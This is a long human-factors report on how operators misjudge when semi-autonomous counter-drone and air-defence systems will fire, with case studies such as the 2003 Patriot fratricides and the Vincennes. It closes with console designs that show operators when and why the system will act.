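Suppose the system holds fire on drone C, an attacker, because a friendly aircraft is in the same sector. The operator may easily conclude that the system has identified C as friendly, since friendly aircraft are a common reason for holding fire. An operator who believes this will stop watching C, and may even tell the friendly pilot that the area is clear. An operator who instead thinks the magazine is empty will send for ammunition, which does not help, but will still know that C is coming.

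Four pilots in the simulator handled the aborted take-off correctly by disconnecting the autothrottle at once. One of them thought this was simply standard procedure and did not know what would happen if he left it connected. He would have passed a test that checked only the action, but he would have had no reason to disconnect the autothrottle in a situation the procedure did not cover.

The researchers saw the same thing while observing ten crews in training on the 737-300. Pilots learned the standard tasks fairly quickly as recipes, but a pilot who could describe what the autothrottle does in a normal take-off and climb often could not apply that knowledge to an aborted take-off. Psychologists call this inert knowledge, which a person can recite but does not use when it matters. A drone operator could likewise list all seven tests in a classroom and still read C as friendly.

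### Misjudging the veto window

The veto window changes length from one drone to the next. If the console in the example has a reject command, the operator's time to use it on a drone at 1,500 metres before launch depends on speed:

| Speed of the drone | Range at which the system may fire by itself | Time to reject a drone now at 1,500 m |
|---|---|---|
| 14 m/s | 594 m | 65 s |
| 30 m/s | 930 m | 19 s |
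| 40 m/s | 1,140 m | 9 s |
| 50 m/s | 1,350 m | 3 s |
| 60 m/s | 1,560 m | None |

A drone that flies a quarter faster than B leaves the operator a third of the time. An operator who has learned from practice to expect "about nine seconds" will have six seconds less than expected, although the two symbols move across the map at much the same speed. If the interceptor can be recalled in flight, the operator has up to 15 more seconds, but can't use them without knowing about the recall. Someone trained on interceptors and then moved to a gun may wrongly expect the same extra time.

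Operators can also be wrong about which command stops the system. The experimenters asked the 20 pilots how they would get out of the automatic approach mode if air traffic control told them to turn away from other traffic. Three knew all three ways, three knew two, and seven knew none. The other seven gave at least one way that worked and at least one that did not. Six pilots wrongly believed that pressing the approach button again would switch the mode off.

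The questionnaire included a real case in which controllers ordered a crew on final approach to hold their altitude and turn left by 90 degrees. The pilots tried two other modes, neither of which would engage, and then switched off all the automatic flight systems. An operator with three seconds to reject a drone flying at 50 metres per second may not have time for even one failed attempt. No published study appears to have measured how well counter-drone operators judge the length of the window, or how often they choose a command that does not work.

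### Changes of authority that go unnoticed

The errors described so far can occur even when the system's authority to fire stays the same, but that authority can also change during a shift. After a radar revises its speed estimate or a headquarters raises the time limit, the system may fire on a drone for which it would previously have requested approval. Because the operator did not cause the change, they have no particular reason to check for it.

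Early computers changed mode only when the user did something, and a mode error usually meant typing the right command in the wrong mode. When machines change mode by themselves, users can also make the error of failing to step in. Pilots who answered the questionnaire gave 28 reports of mode changes they had not commanded. The most common occurred when the aircraft was climbing or descending too steeply to keep its speed in range. The system then dropped the vertical speed the pilot had chosen and changed to another mode, which could dramatically change the aircraft's rate of climb or descent.

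An operator's input can also change more than the operator intended. Before an airliner crashed at Bangalore in 1990, the pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the previously selected one. Within that range, the selection also put the autopilot into a mode that let the engines run down to idle. The crew apparently did not notice until ten seconds before impact, too late to prevent the crash. Similarly, the operator of a counter-drone system might enlarge a zone to watch more airspace and unintentionally enlarge the area in which the system may fire.

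People are especially poor at noticing that something has disappeared. The experimenters in the 737 simulator switched off the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Its indicator and the steering bars vanished from the display the pilots were looking at, yet some took several minutes to realise that anything was wrong, though nobody timed this precisely. The same problem applies to the failed receiver for friendly aircraft in the earlier example, where the only sign that a sector has become open to automatic fire may be that a small "inhibit" marker is no longer on the map.

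Eye tracking cannot reliably show whether an operator has noticed a change. In one eye-tracking experiment, airline crews relied little on the display that announces the autopilot's modes and kept track of the modes by various other means. Mumaw and Billman point out in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that looking at an indication does not guarantee that a person is aware of it or understands it, and that people can know things they have not looked at. A recording of an operator looking at the word "automatic" would therefore show very little about whether that operator expected the system to fire.

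Operators can just as easily miss changes that other people make. Several consoles may control one system, and a supervisor in another room may change the mode while the operator is watching a video feed. At a shift change, the new operator takes over all the settings without having seen anyone choose them.

### Watching without following

Operators under supervised autonomy spend most of a shift watching, which seems to weaken their grasp of what is going on. In an experiment on a navigation task, people worked with an expert system (software that draws conclusions from stored rules) until it failed. Those with poorer awareness of the situation were slower to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept, and the researchers thought the most likely cause of the loss was the shift from actively processing information to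 passively receiving it.

That finding led researchers to look for arrangements between manual work and full automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes such intermediate levels as a way to keep the operator involved and tests a range of them in a simulated control task. For drone defence, this supports requiring approval at least some of the time, so that the operator keeps making decisions. The argument is weaker if the operator approves without weighing the evidence, because pressing a button every few minutes is then nearly as passive as watching.

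Operators can go from bored to overloaded within seconds. False alarms from radar clutter, noise and harmless drones tire them and make them worse at telling one object from another, according to Doroftei and colleagues. During an attack by several drones, a cascade of alarms can leave operators reacting to each event with no chance to think ahead. At a hypothetical rate of one alert every 30 seconds, an operator would see 960 in an eight-hour shift. After so many alerts, the operator has probably learned to clear them without reading them, and may miss a change of mode if the message appears in the same corner and colour.

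Putting the reasons on the screen does not solve this by itself. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021), in *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, showed 26 students recordings of simulated missions in which several drones searched for people. The drones changed their behaviour on their own, for example by flying lower and slower in mist, and the interface explained each change. When several events happened at once, 83% of the students could not understand or check them all. The students knew small drones from a software course but were not trained operators, and they neither controlled the drones nor had to decide whether to shoot. An operator with a weapon and a few seconds per drone is unlikely to find the task easier.

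The experiment also included a false explanation from a drone that mistook a ball for a person and began to track it. The students could discover the mistake only by comparing the stated reason with the video. A counter-drone operator who reads "hostile, 0.95" faces the same problem, because the label explains the shot only if the target is hostile.

### What one unexplained action does next

A surprised operator first wants to know what happened. Pilots in highly automated cockpits are said to ask three questions most often: what is it doing, why did it do that, and what will it do next? Trying to answer the second is a poor use of time while other drones are approaching. Suppose drones A and B are on the screen together, and the system fires on A without a request for approval. The operator spends ten seconds reading the event log to find out why. In that time, which the operator could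 have used to stop the next shot, B passes the 1,140-metre mark and the system fires on it as well.

An operator who found no answer may reject the next automatic shot just to regain control. If the target is a drone like A, the operator has 2.5 seconds to change their mind but needs five to review the target, so a needless rejection probably lets the drone through. Some pilots who answered the questionnaire described a milder form of this distrust. They lost confidence in the steering bars after the bars commanded abrupt or seemingly needless changes of pitch.

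*Switching the automation off* is the more lasting version. Many pilots treated the simpler control panel as a separate system they could "escape" to when the flight computer became too complicated, although both were parts of one system. This is often sensible in an airliner. But on an air base, manual mode means every shot needs approval, and in the earlier example one operator could approve only three shots against six drones. The choice looks harmless when nothing is attacking, because the system then behaves much the same in either mode.

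Other operators stop questioning automatic shots. If every shot they could not explain turned out to have hit a hostile drone, experience seems to justify accepting the next one without a check. Kahn et al. cite research in which drivers who had first used a more capable automated system tended to trust other, possibly less capable systems just as much. The pilots' case suggests that operators can also come to this more slowly. As long as the pilots could work around the modes they did not understand, they had less and less reason to learn them. Blind acceptance is dangerous when the software has mislabelled a survey drone, while the urge to override is dangerous during a real attack.

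It is hard to predict which reaction will follow. The nearest recent evidence is *The Impact of Automation Failure on Unmanned Aircraft System Operators’ Performance* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which varied how often and how severely automation failed while people ran several simulated subsystems at once. Frequency and severity had different effects, and the researchers caution against treating all failures alike. The automation in that experiment malfunctioned, whereas the system that fires on drone A is working as designed. Operators who cannot tell the difference might react the same way, but the experiment did not test that.

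Asking operators how much they trust the system is not enough either. In one US Army experiment, aviators' self-reported trust was insufficient to predict how they used the automation in a simulated multitasking test. In another, 22 drone operators worked with a target identification aid of either high or low reliability. The difference in reliability affected their trust and use of the aid less than planned, and the effect depended on how tired they were. A counter-drone operator may therefore react differently to a surprise when tired.

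The effects can also outlast the shift. An operator unsettled by the shot at A might switch the console to manual and go home without mentioning it. If the next operator has only seen the system fire by itself, they will wait for it to engage the next drone.

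## Accidents and near misses in automated defence

Accidents usually lead to inquiries, which can document mistakes, such as misreading a console, that might leave no trace on a quiet shift. The fullest public record concerns the Patriot missile system, which shot down two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot crews were watching for missiles and aircraft rather than small drones, but they faced much the same problem as counter-drone crews because their system could fire by itself and gave them very little time to stop it.

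### How Patriot came to fire by itself

Patriot requires approval for each shot in semi-automatic mode but not in automatic mode, which is a form of supervised autonomy. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He argues that Patriot is far more likely than Safeguard to classify a track wrongly because it operates in much more cluttered airspace. In automatic mode, Patriot's operators also had few ways to influence an engagement other than stopping it.

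When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews had to stop Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles that flew too fast for a person to handle each step. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and according to Hawley the Army came away overconfident. In a 1992 paper, he summarised the known dangers of such automation. He also urged Patriot's developers to be cautious, without success.

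*The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) credits Patriot with successful engagements of ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars while in a "fully automatic, operator-monitored mode". But an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) acknowledged that the Army had spent 12 years training the officers who control Patriot's fire to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

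### The Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery had permission to fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles. The system classified a British Tornado as one, and the battery's crew had been trained to trust the system's classifications. A Patriot missile destroyed the jet and killed both airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams.

The shot was therefore within the rules, given the label, but the label was wrong, and the Army could have known that this might happen. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) points out that operational tests had already revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army had neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. The Defense Science Board also found that Patriot's identification-friend-or-foe equipment performed poorly. The same problem had come up in training exercises, and the board was "puzzled"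 that nobody had pushed through a fix.

It is less clear how much of a decision the crew made. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users, writes that they had less than ten seconds. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, which Ding quotes, put it at "about one minute". The two figures may measure from different starting points, such as the appearance of the track and the appearance of the label. An operator who needs five seconds to decide has time for one careful look in under ten seconds, but could make several checks in a minute. The British wording also suggests that the crew decided to fire and did not merely fail to stop the system.

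CBS-11, a television station whose reporters had watched a Patriot battalion in Kuwait before the invasion, reported that both jets appeared on Patriot screens as ballistic missiles. The Army laboratory's reports contradict this for the Tornado, and they are the better source because the people who wrote them had read the documents of the official boards of inquiry.

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired a missile at the radar, and nobody was hurt. The National Interest's *Fact: U.S. Air Force Pilots Hated and Feared Army Patriot Missiles* quotes an F-16 pilot as saying, "That's one radar they can't target us with any more." Lock-ons had become so common that some pilots had little sympathy for the crew.

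### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Hawley's 2017 essay gives the most detailed account of how it happened.

After the system shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch. They left the system in automatic mode for ballistic missiles but had batteries put their launchers on standby. Under the seven-test rule, the system still passed the mode test but failed the weapon test, so it could not launch. This worked somewhat like an approval requirement.

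Then the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding explains that Patriot radars could produce such "ghost tracks" when they operated close together and followed the same aircraft. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare for a possible shot, but they were in automatic mode, and only the launchers' standby status was preventing a launch. Hawley thinks the tactical director either did not know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

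A launcher fired the newest type of Patriot missile, which switches on its own seeker near the target. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile that did not exist and detected the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, White, saw the missile coming and tried to dodge it. Hawley believes that the launch crew never knew for certain that they had shot at an aircraft.

A military investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken a Navy jet for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the engagement after launch, when there was enough evidence to do so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

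### How well established is the "ready" order?

The laboratory's reports from 2005 to 2007 support most of this account, including that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and that crews trusted the automation too much. But Hawley's 2007 report summarises the shootdown in one sentence, and its explanation of the causes deliberately omits the operators' individual steps because the boards of inquiry had already covered them. The boards' reports are classified, so the order of events depends on Hawley's essay, which he wrote 14 years after the war and presents as his personal view.

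He was in a good position to know because he had read the boards' documents and interviewed people who knew about the incidents. The Washington Post's mention of a command centre also fits his account. The National Interest reports that after the shootdown, commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes, which suggests that some crews had been using them.

One detail in Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) fits less well: some units began keeping their launchers on standby after the "fratricides", in the plural. If the practice began only after both shootdowns, this precaution was not yet in place on 2 April for the order to remove. The plural may be loose wording, since the article covers both incidents in a few lines.

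The AI Incident Database, which reposts the Washington Post story, says the pilot's death followed "approval to fire". This could mean that someone knowingly approved a shot, or the writer may have been describing the "ready" order, knowing what it caused but not what it was meant to do. The false track is well established, but the misunderstood order is plausible and unconfirmed.

In response, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and no more Patriots were launched in the war. Later software added a function called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement. Crews therefore no longer have to disable their launchers by putting them on standby to gain time to recheck a target.

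Sources also count the errors differently. Hawley's reports give 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine of them successful against ballistic missiles and two against friendly jets, an error rate of 18%. Ding gives three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, or 25%, probably because he includes the incident in which an F-16 attacked a Patriot. Hawley's figure is the better measure of how often the system fired at the wrong target.

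### Hawley's diagnosis: undisciplined automation

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, the head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the laboratory how the branch had reached a point where such incidents were likely. Hawley's team blamed what it called *undisciplined automation*, meaning that designers automate functions, and users adopt them, without enough regard for the effect on human performance. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. With Patriot, they paid little attention to what was left over, whether a person could do it, how to train someone for it, or how reliable the system and its crew would be together.

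Operational tests had found that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but training and procedures did not take this into account. The Army also had too much faith in the technology, and after 1991 the branch's culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Training consisted largely of rote drills, and inexperienced people held key positions. The team believed these conditions led to automation bias among the crews. Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if someone is sitting at the console.

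This explanation is persuasive partly because Hawley had set out much of it before the war. Afterwards, a senior warrant officer on the investigating team told him that his 1992 paper had "predicted everything that happened". But someone who gave a warning has an interest in finding that events confirmed it. Hawley's reports also cover two shootdowns in detail but contain much less about the crews who, with the same training and the same faith in the system, stopped nine missiles.

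Hawley also criticises his own profession. For 20 years, specialists assessing how well soldiers could use Patriot concentrated on displays, controls and questionnaires, and missed the larger change in the operator's role. When tests did reveal human errors, officials tended to call them training problems and then did not fix the training.

### Ding's account: the way the Army bought the software

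Ding, a political scientist, argues that the way the Pentagon has traditionally bought software leads to accidents. Under this "waterfall" method, officials write the requirements, a contractor designs and builds the system, and operators try it only near the end, when changing the basic design is expensive. In Ding's view, this results in confusing interfaces, hidden faults that operators could have helped to find, and known faults that nobody can fix in time.

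The Patriot air defence system was used with three known problems. Hawley said that on one early interface "an insect could land on it even and change the settings", but the Army fielded it because it had already spent the money. The second problem was a timing error in the software, which made tracking less accurate the longer the computer ran. In 1991 this caused a Patriot battery to miss a Scud that hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. Specialists had already written a patch, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for long periods without restarting it. The third problem was that Patriot misidentified targets, which tests had revealed before 2003.

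Ding contrasts his theory with two older ones. The theory of *normal accidents* holds that complex systems whose parts affect each other quickly will inevitably fail in unexpected ways. The ghost track is a good example, but Ding notes that the misidentification of the Tornado was a known risk. The theory of *high-reliability organisations* holds that experienced, watchful crews can prevent such failures. Ding doubts they could have here, since even experts would have had little time to overrule the label and poor information to go on.

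Ding and Hawley agree on much. Ding cites Hawley repeatedly, and Hawley also criticises the Pentagon's purchasing process, which he calls an "irreversible waterfall". They differ mainly on how much a better crew could have achieved. Ding thinks improving the operators treats only the symptoms, while Hawley considers a high level of expertise essential, although he also doubts that people can reliably supervise such a system at all.

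The "ready" order gives each theory some support but does not settle which is right. If it happened as Hawley describes, a tactical director who understood the automatic mode better would not have given it, or would first have had the batteries switch modes, which supports Hawley. But commanders used standby because the designers had given them a mode that was almost all or nothing, which supports Ding. However, the standby practice was at most ten days old, so consultation during development could not have covered it.

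Later evidence does not separate the two explanations either. When the Army tested new Patriot software in 2006, Hawley found that friendly-fire incidents and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". The software was meant to correct many of the faults seen in the war, but the test unit's training had also fallen short of its goals.

Ding's theory also has a problem, because the waterfall method produced most American military software, including reliable systems as well as dangerous ones. His one contrasting case is the Air Force software that planned flights out of Kabul in 2021. Its developers worked closely with users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. This is encouraging, but Ding acknowledges that it is a single operation, in which errors had very different consequences from errors in a weapon.

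### USS Vincennes: people fired

By contrast, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes, Will Rogers III, rather than the ship's automation, decided to fire on 3 July 1988. The ship was in the Strait of Hormuz investigating reports that Iranian speedboats were attacking merchant ships. Its Aegis combat system could automate much of the process, from tracking to firing.

The crew of the USS Vincennes believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was descending towards them, but the aircraft was Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that was still climbing. The ship fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner. Only four minutes had passed between the aircraft's appearance on the radar and the decision to fire.

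The official investigation found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including that the aircraft was climbing. Investigators mostly blamed human error under stress. One explanation was "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously discounted whatever did not fit. Later studies put more weight on information overload and awkward displays.

It remains unclear why several people reported a descent. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number, after which the old number went to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Anyone who asked about the old number would then have received the altitude of the wrong aircraft. The crew may also have read falling range figures as falling altitude. The display had no indicator for rate of climb or descent, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times.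 A systems engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

In all these explanations, the crew knew who had authority to fire but did not know what they were firing at. Requiring a person's approval would have made no difference, because people approved the firing.

### USS Missouri: a gun that fired at a decoy

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the frigate USS Jarrett was near the battleship USS Missouri and had its Phalanx gun set to engage targets automatically. When Iraq fired a missile at the ships, Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of reflective material meant to draw radar-guided missiles away. Jarrett's gun locked on to the chaff and fired. Four rounds hit Missouri, two or three miles away, but nobody was hurt.

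The machine treated a friendly decoy as a threat. It is less clear whether Jarrett's crew expected the gun to fire at that moment, so the case is weak evidence about operators misreading the gun's authority to fire. It does show that a target can pass all seven tests while a friendly ship is in danger, because none of the tests checks what lies beyond the target. Blocking fire in the direction of friendly ships would have stopped the gun, but it would also have left a gap in the defence on that side.

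### Lasers on the Mexican border

The clearest recent cases in drone defence happened in Texas in February 2026. Near El Paso, Customs and Border Protection (CBP) officials used a Defense Department laser against what they took for a drone crossing from Mexico. It was a party balloon, according to DT Next's *Counter-drone technologies are evolving*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the local airspace, apparently for fear that the laser could endanger other aircraft. Mediaite's *U.S. Military Reportedly Shoots Down DHS Drone in Texas* gives two rival explanations for the closure. An official told NBC News that drones from Mexican cartels had entered US airspace, while CBS News reported a disagreement over drone tests.

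Later that month the military used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from the Army base at Fort Bliss. *Military shoots down Customs and Border Protection drone with a laser* (Slayton, 2026) quotes a joint statement in which the agencies involved called it a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace and said the military had used its counter-drone authorities. AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone* reports that Pentagon officials told the New York Times the law required them to coordinate with the FAA but not to obtain its approval. Democratic members of Congress blamed poor coordination and insufficient operator training, and Senator Tammy Duckworth called for an investigation.

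The organisation that fired is known in both incidents, as is the authority for firing at Fort Hancock. There is no evidence that either laser fired automatically, and the joint statement's wording is consistent with either a soldier's decision or automatic fire. The agencies promised to communicate better with each other. If the laser crew did not know about the CBP flight, the case resembles that of the late survey drone.

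The Army has since reported that its border laser has destroyed 11 aircraft and cut drone activity by 75% (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). The Army operates the laser and supplied these figures itself. They would show how often the laser makes mistakes only if the Army also established what each of the 11 aircraft was.

### A drone boat with its safety lock off

A 2025 accident during US Navy testing off California involved no weapon or target. Reuters reported that an uncrewed boat suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain fell into the water. Someone had disabled a safety lock by mistake. The people nearby apparently thought the uncrewed boat could not move by itself, much as the tactical director may have thought the Patriot launchers could not fire by themselves.

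### Misread authority or wrong identification

The cases can be sorted by whether someone or something identified the target wrongly, and whether people misunderstood what the machine was free to do:

| Case | Wrong identification | Misread authority |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Yes, airliner taken for a fighter | No, people decided to fire |
| Missouri, 1991 | Yes, chaff taken for a threat | Unknown |
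| Tornado, 2003 | Yes, jet taken for an anti-radiation missile | Not established |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Yes, false track taken for a ballistic missile | Yes, if Hawley's account of the order is right |
| Drone boat, 2025 | No target | Yes, apparently |
| El Paso, 2026 | Yes, balloon taken for a drone | No sign of it |
| Fort Hancock, 2026 | Yes, friendly drone taken for a threat | No sign of it |

Dhahran fits neither column. The software could no longer track the missile accurately, and the soldiers relied on a defence that had stopped working.

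Wrong identification appears much more often in the table than misread authority, but it may not be more common on shift. If the system fires at a hostile drone when the operator expected it to wait, the defence still succeeds, though the operator may be puzzled. Suppose, with invented values, that operators misread the system's authority in one engagement in 10, and that the software independently mislabels a friendly aircraft as hostile in one in 20. Both errors would then occur together in one engagement in 200. Of every 20 misreadings, 19 would involve a correctly identified target and probably never reach an inquiry.

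Cases where operators wrongly expect the system to fire on its own are also hard to find in the records. If a drone gets through while they wait, investigators may blame a missed detection or a slow crew. They would find the real cause only by asking the operators what they had expected the system to do.

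## Showing operators when and why the system will act

Operators have to guess what the system will do because most consoles don't show the conditions that decide it. Before a shot, a console could show which drones the system may fire at without approval. Afterwards, it could show why the system fired at one drone and not at another that looked the same. Each addition takes up screen space and seconds of the operator's attention. In several experiments, people who received more explanation also became more willing to go along with the machine when it was wrong.

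### What the console can show before a shot

An operator who sees the label "AUTO" has to remember what it permits. At the invented air base, a better label would be "AUTOMATIC FIRE ON: may fire at hostile drones without approval", and the other setting could read "APPROVAL REQUIRED: never fires unless you approve". The console could also show when the setting last changed and who changed it. "Since 13:40, previous crew" would have alerted the new operator at North Base, who had trusted the order board. If someone also enters the order in the software, the console can warn the operator when the setting doesn't match it.

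The mode is only one of the seven tests, so the operator also needs to know what the system will do about each drone. Each test can pass or fail, which gives 2⁷ = 128 combinations. In 96 of them, no weapon can reach the drone or an inhibit applies, so nobody can fire. In 31 the system requests approval, and in one it fires by itself. Three marks cover all 128 cases, which nobody could work through in five seconds: "will ask", "will act" and "may not act". The software can produce the marks easily because it already runs the tests on every track. Marking every bird and airliner would make the important tracks hard to find, so designers might mark only those that the software labels as hostile or unknown drones.

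The authority boundary is hard to draw on the map because it moves with each drone's estimated speed, so a single ring would be correct for only one speed. A tick on each drone's projected path, labeled with the seconds until the drone's mark changes, would work at any speed. The tick would jump whenever the radar revised the drone's speed, but the jumps would at least show the operator how uncertain the boundary is. In the counter-drone trials that Doroftei and colleagues describe, similar overlays, such as a cone showing a drone's likely path, led operators to anticipate targets instead of chasing them.

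When a mark changes, the operator also needs the cause, because the right response depends on it:

| What happened | Announcement | What the operator might do |
|---|---|---|
| The friendly aircraft left drone C's sector | "C: now WILL ACT. Friendly aircraft has left" | Nothing |
| The receiver for friendly aircraft failed | "C: now WILL ACT. Friendly-aircraft receiver FAILED" | Reject C or switch to manual |
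| The radar revised drone B's speed | "B: now WILL ACT. Speed is 60 m/s, not 40" | Check B's label at once |
| Headquarters raised the time limit | "All drones: acts with 12 s left, not 6. Set by HQ" | Expect less time for every decision |

In both of the first two rows, the inhibit marker disappears from the map. People are poor at noticing when something disappears, so the console should make something appear instead.

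Frequent announcements can become a nuisance, so Doroftei and colleagues recommend grouping alerts and suppressing rapid repeats from the same track, which kept operators from being overwhelmed by alarms. But if a drone's confidence score hovers near the threshold, its mark may change four times in a few seconds, and an operator who hears only the first announcement will have the wrong status in mind. The software can safely suppress the sound and text if it keeps the mark up to date.

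The paper's checklist for counter-drone interfaces has eight items, including alerts, camera control, replay and weather, but none covers whether the system may fire without approval. One reason may be that most EU countries reserve active countermeasures for the military or specialised police, so many civilian operators can only detect drones and report them. The paper does recommend that the interface show which actions local law allows, and an indicator for automatic fire would be a natural addition.

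### Drones A, B and C on two consoles

Suppose the three attack drones from the earlier example are on the screen at once. The interceptors can accept a recall command in flight, and the console has a reject command that stops automatic fire on one track. One version of the console gives bare messages and the other gives reasons:

| Moment | Bare console | Console with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| System fires at A | "Target engaged" | "FIRING at A. Too late to ask. 15 s to recall" |
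| Afterwards | Nothing | "Fired at A without asking: 2.5 s left, limit 6 s" |
| System requests approval for B | "Approve?" | "Approve B? Fires by itself in 9 s. REJECT to stop" |
| Nobody answers | "Target engaged" | "Fired at B without approval: no answer in 9 s" |
| System holds fire on C | Nothing | "CANNOT FIRE at C. Friendly aircraft in sector. 2.5 s to clear it" |
| C gets through | Nothing | "Did not fire at C: friendly aircraft in sector until too late" |

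The bare console shows the operator the same two words for A and B, although the system fired at A because there was no time for anyone to decide and at B because nobody had made a decision. The console would have shown the same words if the operator had approved firing at B.

B's nine-second countdown runs until the system may fire. A has no countdown before launch, because the system fires as soon as all the tests pass. Designers could delay the launch to allow a veto, but by 2.5 seconds at most. Even a two-second delay would leave the interceptor meeting A at 320 metres, only 20 metres short of the limit, and would still give the operator less than the five seconds a decision takes. A countdown of the time left to recall the interceptor is more useful, provided it ends at the last moment when a recall still works. If the command takes two seconds to reach the interceptor and turn it away,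 this countdown should start at 13 seconds. With a gun, the console should offer no recall.

It is also hard to single out one "deciding condition", because the system could fire at A only because all seven tests passed, so each was decisive. Listing all seven would be complete, but the operator probably wants to know why the system fired at A and not at B. According to earlier research cited by Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, a useful explanation covers both why a system made a decision and why it did not make a different one. The software can find the difference by comparing the test results for two tracks. A and B differ only in the time test, while A and C differ only in the inhibit.

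When the system holds fire, giving only one reason can mislead the operator. Software that checks a chain of conditions often stops at the first one that fails. Suppose C has flown on to 880 metres and the friendly aircraft is still in its sector. The inhibit applies, but no interceptor could now reach C in time either. An operator who reads only about the friendly aircraft will radio the pilot to turn away, then wait for a shot that cannot come. The software should therefore run every test even after one has failed, and list first any failure that nobody can fix. An operator who sees "Too late to intercept C" at the top knows to warn people on the base to take cover.

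A short replay can help too. Doroftei and colleagues found that replaying the last 15 to 30 seconds was useful during a shift as well as in later reviews, because operators could catch near misses and recover lost tracks. If the replay included the marks, an operator surprised by the shot at B could see that the system had requested approval nine seconds earlier.

### The three levels of the transparency model

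Designers of such displays often start from a model by Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report. The model builds on Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, then understand what it means, then project what will happen next. Chen and colleagues apply these three steps to what an operator needs to know about a machine. They define transparency as how well an interface helps the operator understand the machine's intent, performance, plans and reasoning.

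| Level | What the operator learns | Drone B | Drone C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's state, goals and proposed action | "Requesting approval to fire at B" | "Not firing at C" |
| 2 | Its reasoning and the limits on what it can do | "Hostile, 0.95. More than 6 s left to decide" | "Friendly aircraft in sector" |
| 3 | The expected result, the chance of success and the uncertainty | "Fires by itself in 9 s, hits B at about 540 m" | "C will get through unless launch within 2.5 s" |

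In Endsley's theory, each level builds on the one before. Chen and colleagues argue that transparency need not be cumulative, and that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the likely result, levels 1 and 3. That works well for B, at least for avoiding surprise, but badly for C, because the friendly aircraft is a level 2 reason and the only thing the operator can do anything about. A better design rule might be to show the reasoning whenever the operator can act on it in time, and otherwise to save it for later.

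Chen and colleagues point out that a display which reveals a machine to be unreliable should make people trust it less, so the model does not aim to increase trust. They judge a display by four outcomes, named after terms in signal detection theory. Accepting the machine's decision is a hit when the machine is right and a false alarm when it is wrong. Overruling it is a miss when the machine is right and a correct rejection when it is wrong. For example, letting the system fire at drone A is a hit, and letting it fire at a survey drone that the software has mislabelled as hostile is a false alarm. A good display should therefore increase both hits and correct rejections.

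Chen and colleagues also expected that reading more information would add to the operator's work. They suggested that the computer should calculate the projections and show them graphically, for example by using an icon's size and opacity to show time to target. The tick on the flight path follows the same idea.

A later paper on the model, *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency And Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, argues that information should flow in both directions once machines act as teammates. At the air base, an operator could press a "reviewing" button for B, and the system would hold fire until the last safe moment. B would be at 900 metres by then instead of 1,140, so the operator would have 15 seconds to decide instead of nine.

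### What the trials found

A review by DST Group, the Australian defence research agency, found only five studies that had varied the level of transparency. There are many more now. Most test a decision aid that recommends which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and the participant accepts or rejects the advice. In one of the earliest, *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. A later review of that work reports that participants used the advice more accurately with more transparency, without deciding more slowly or perceiving a higher workload.

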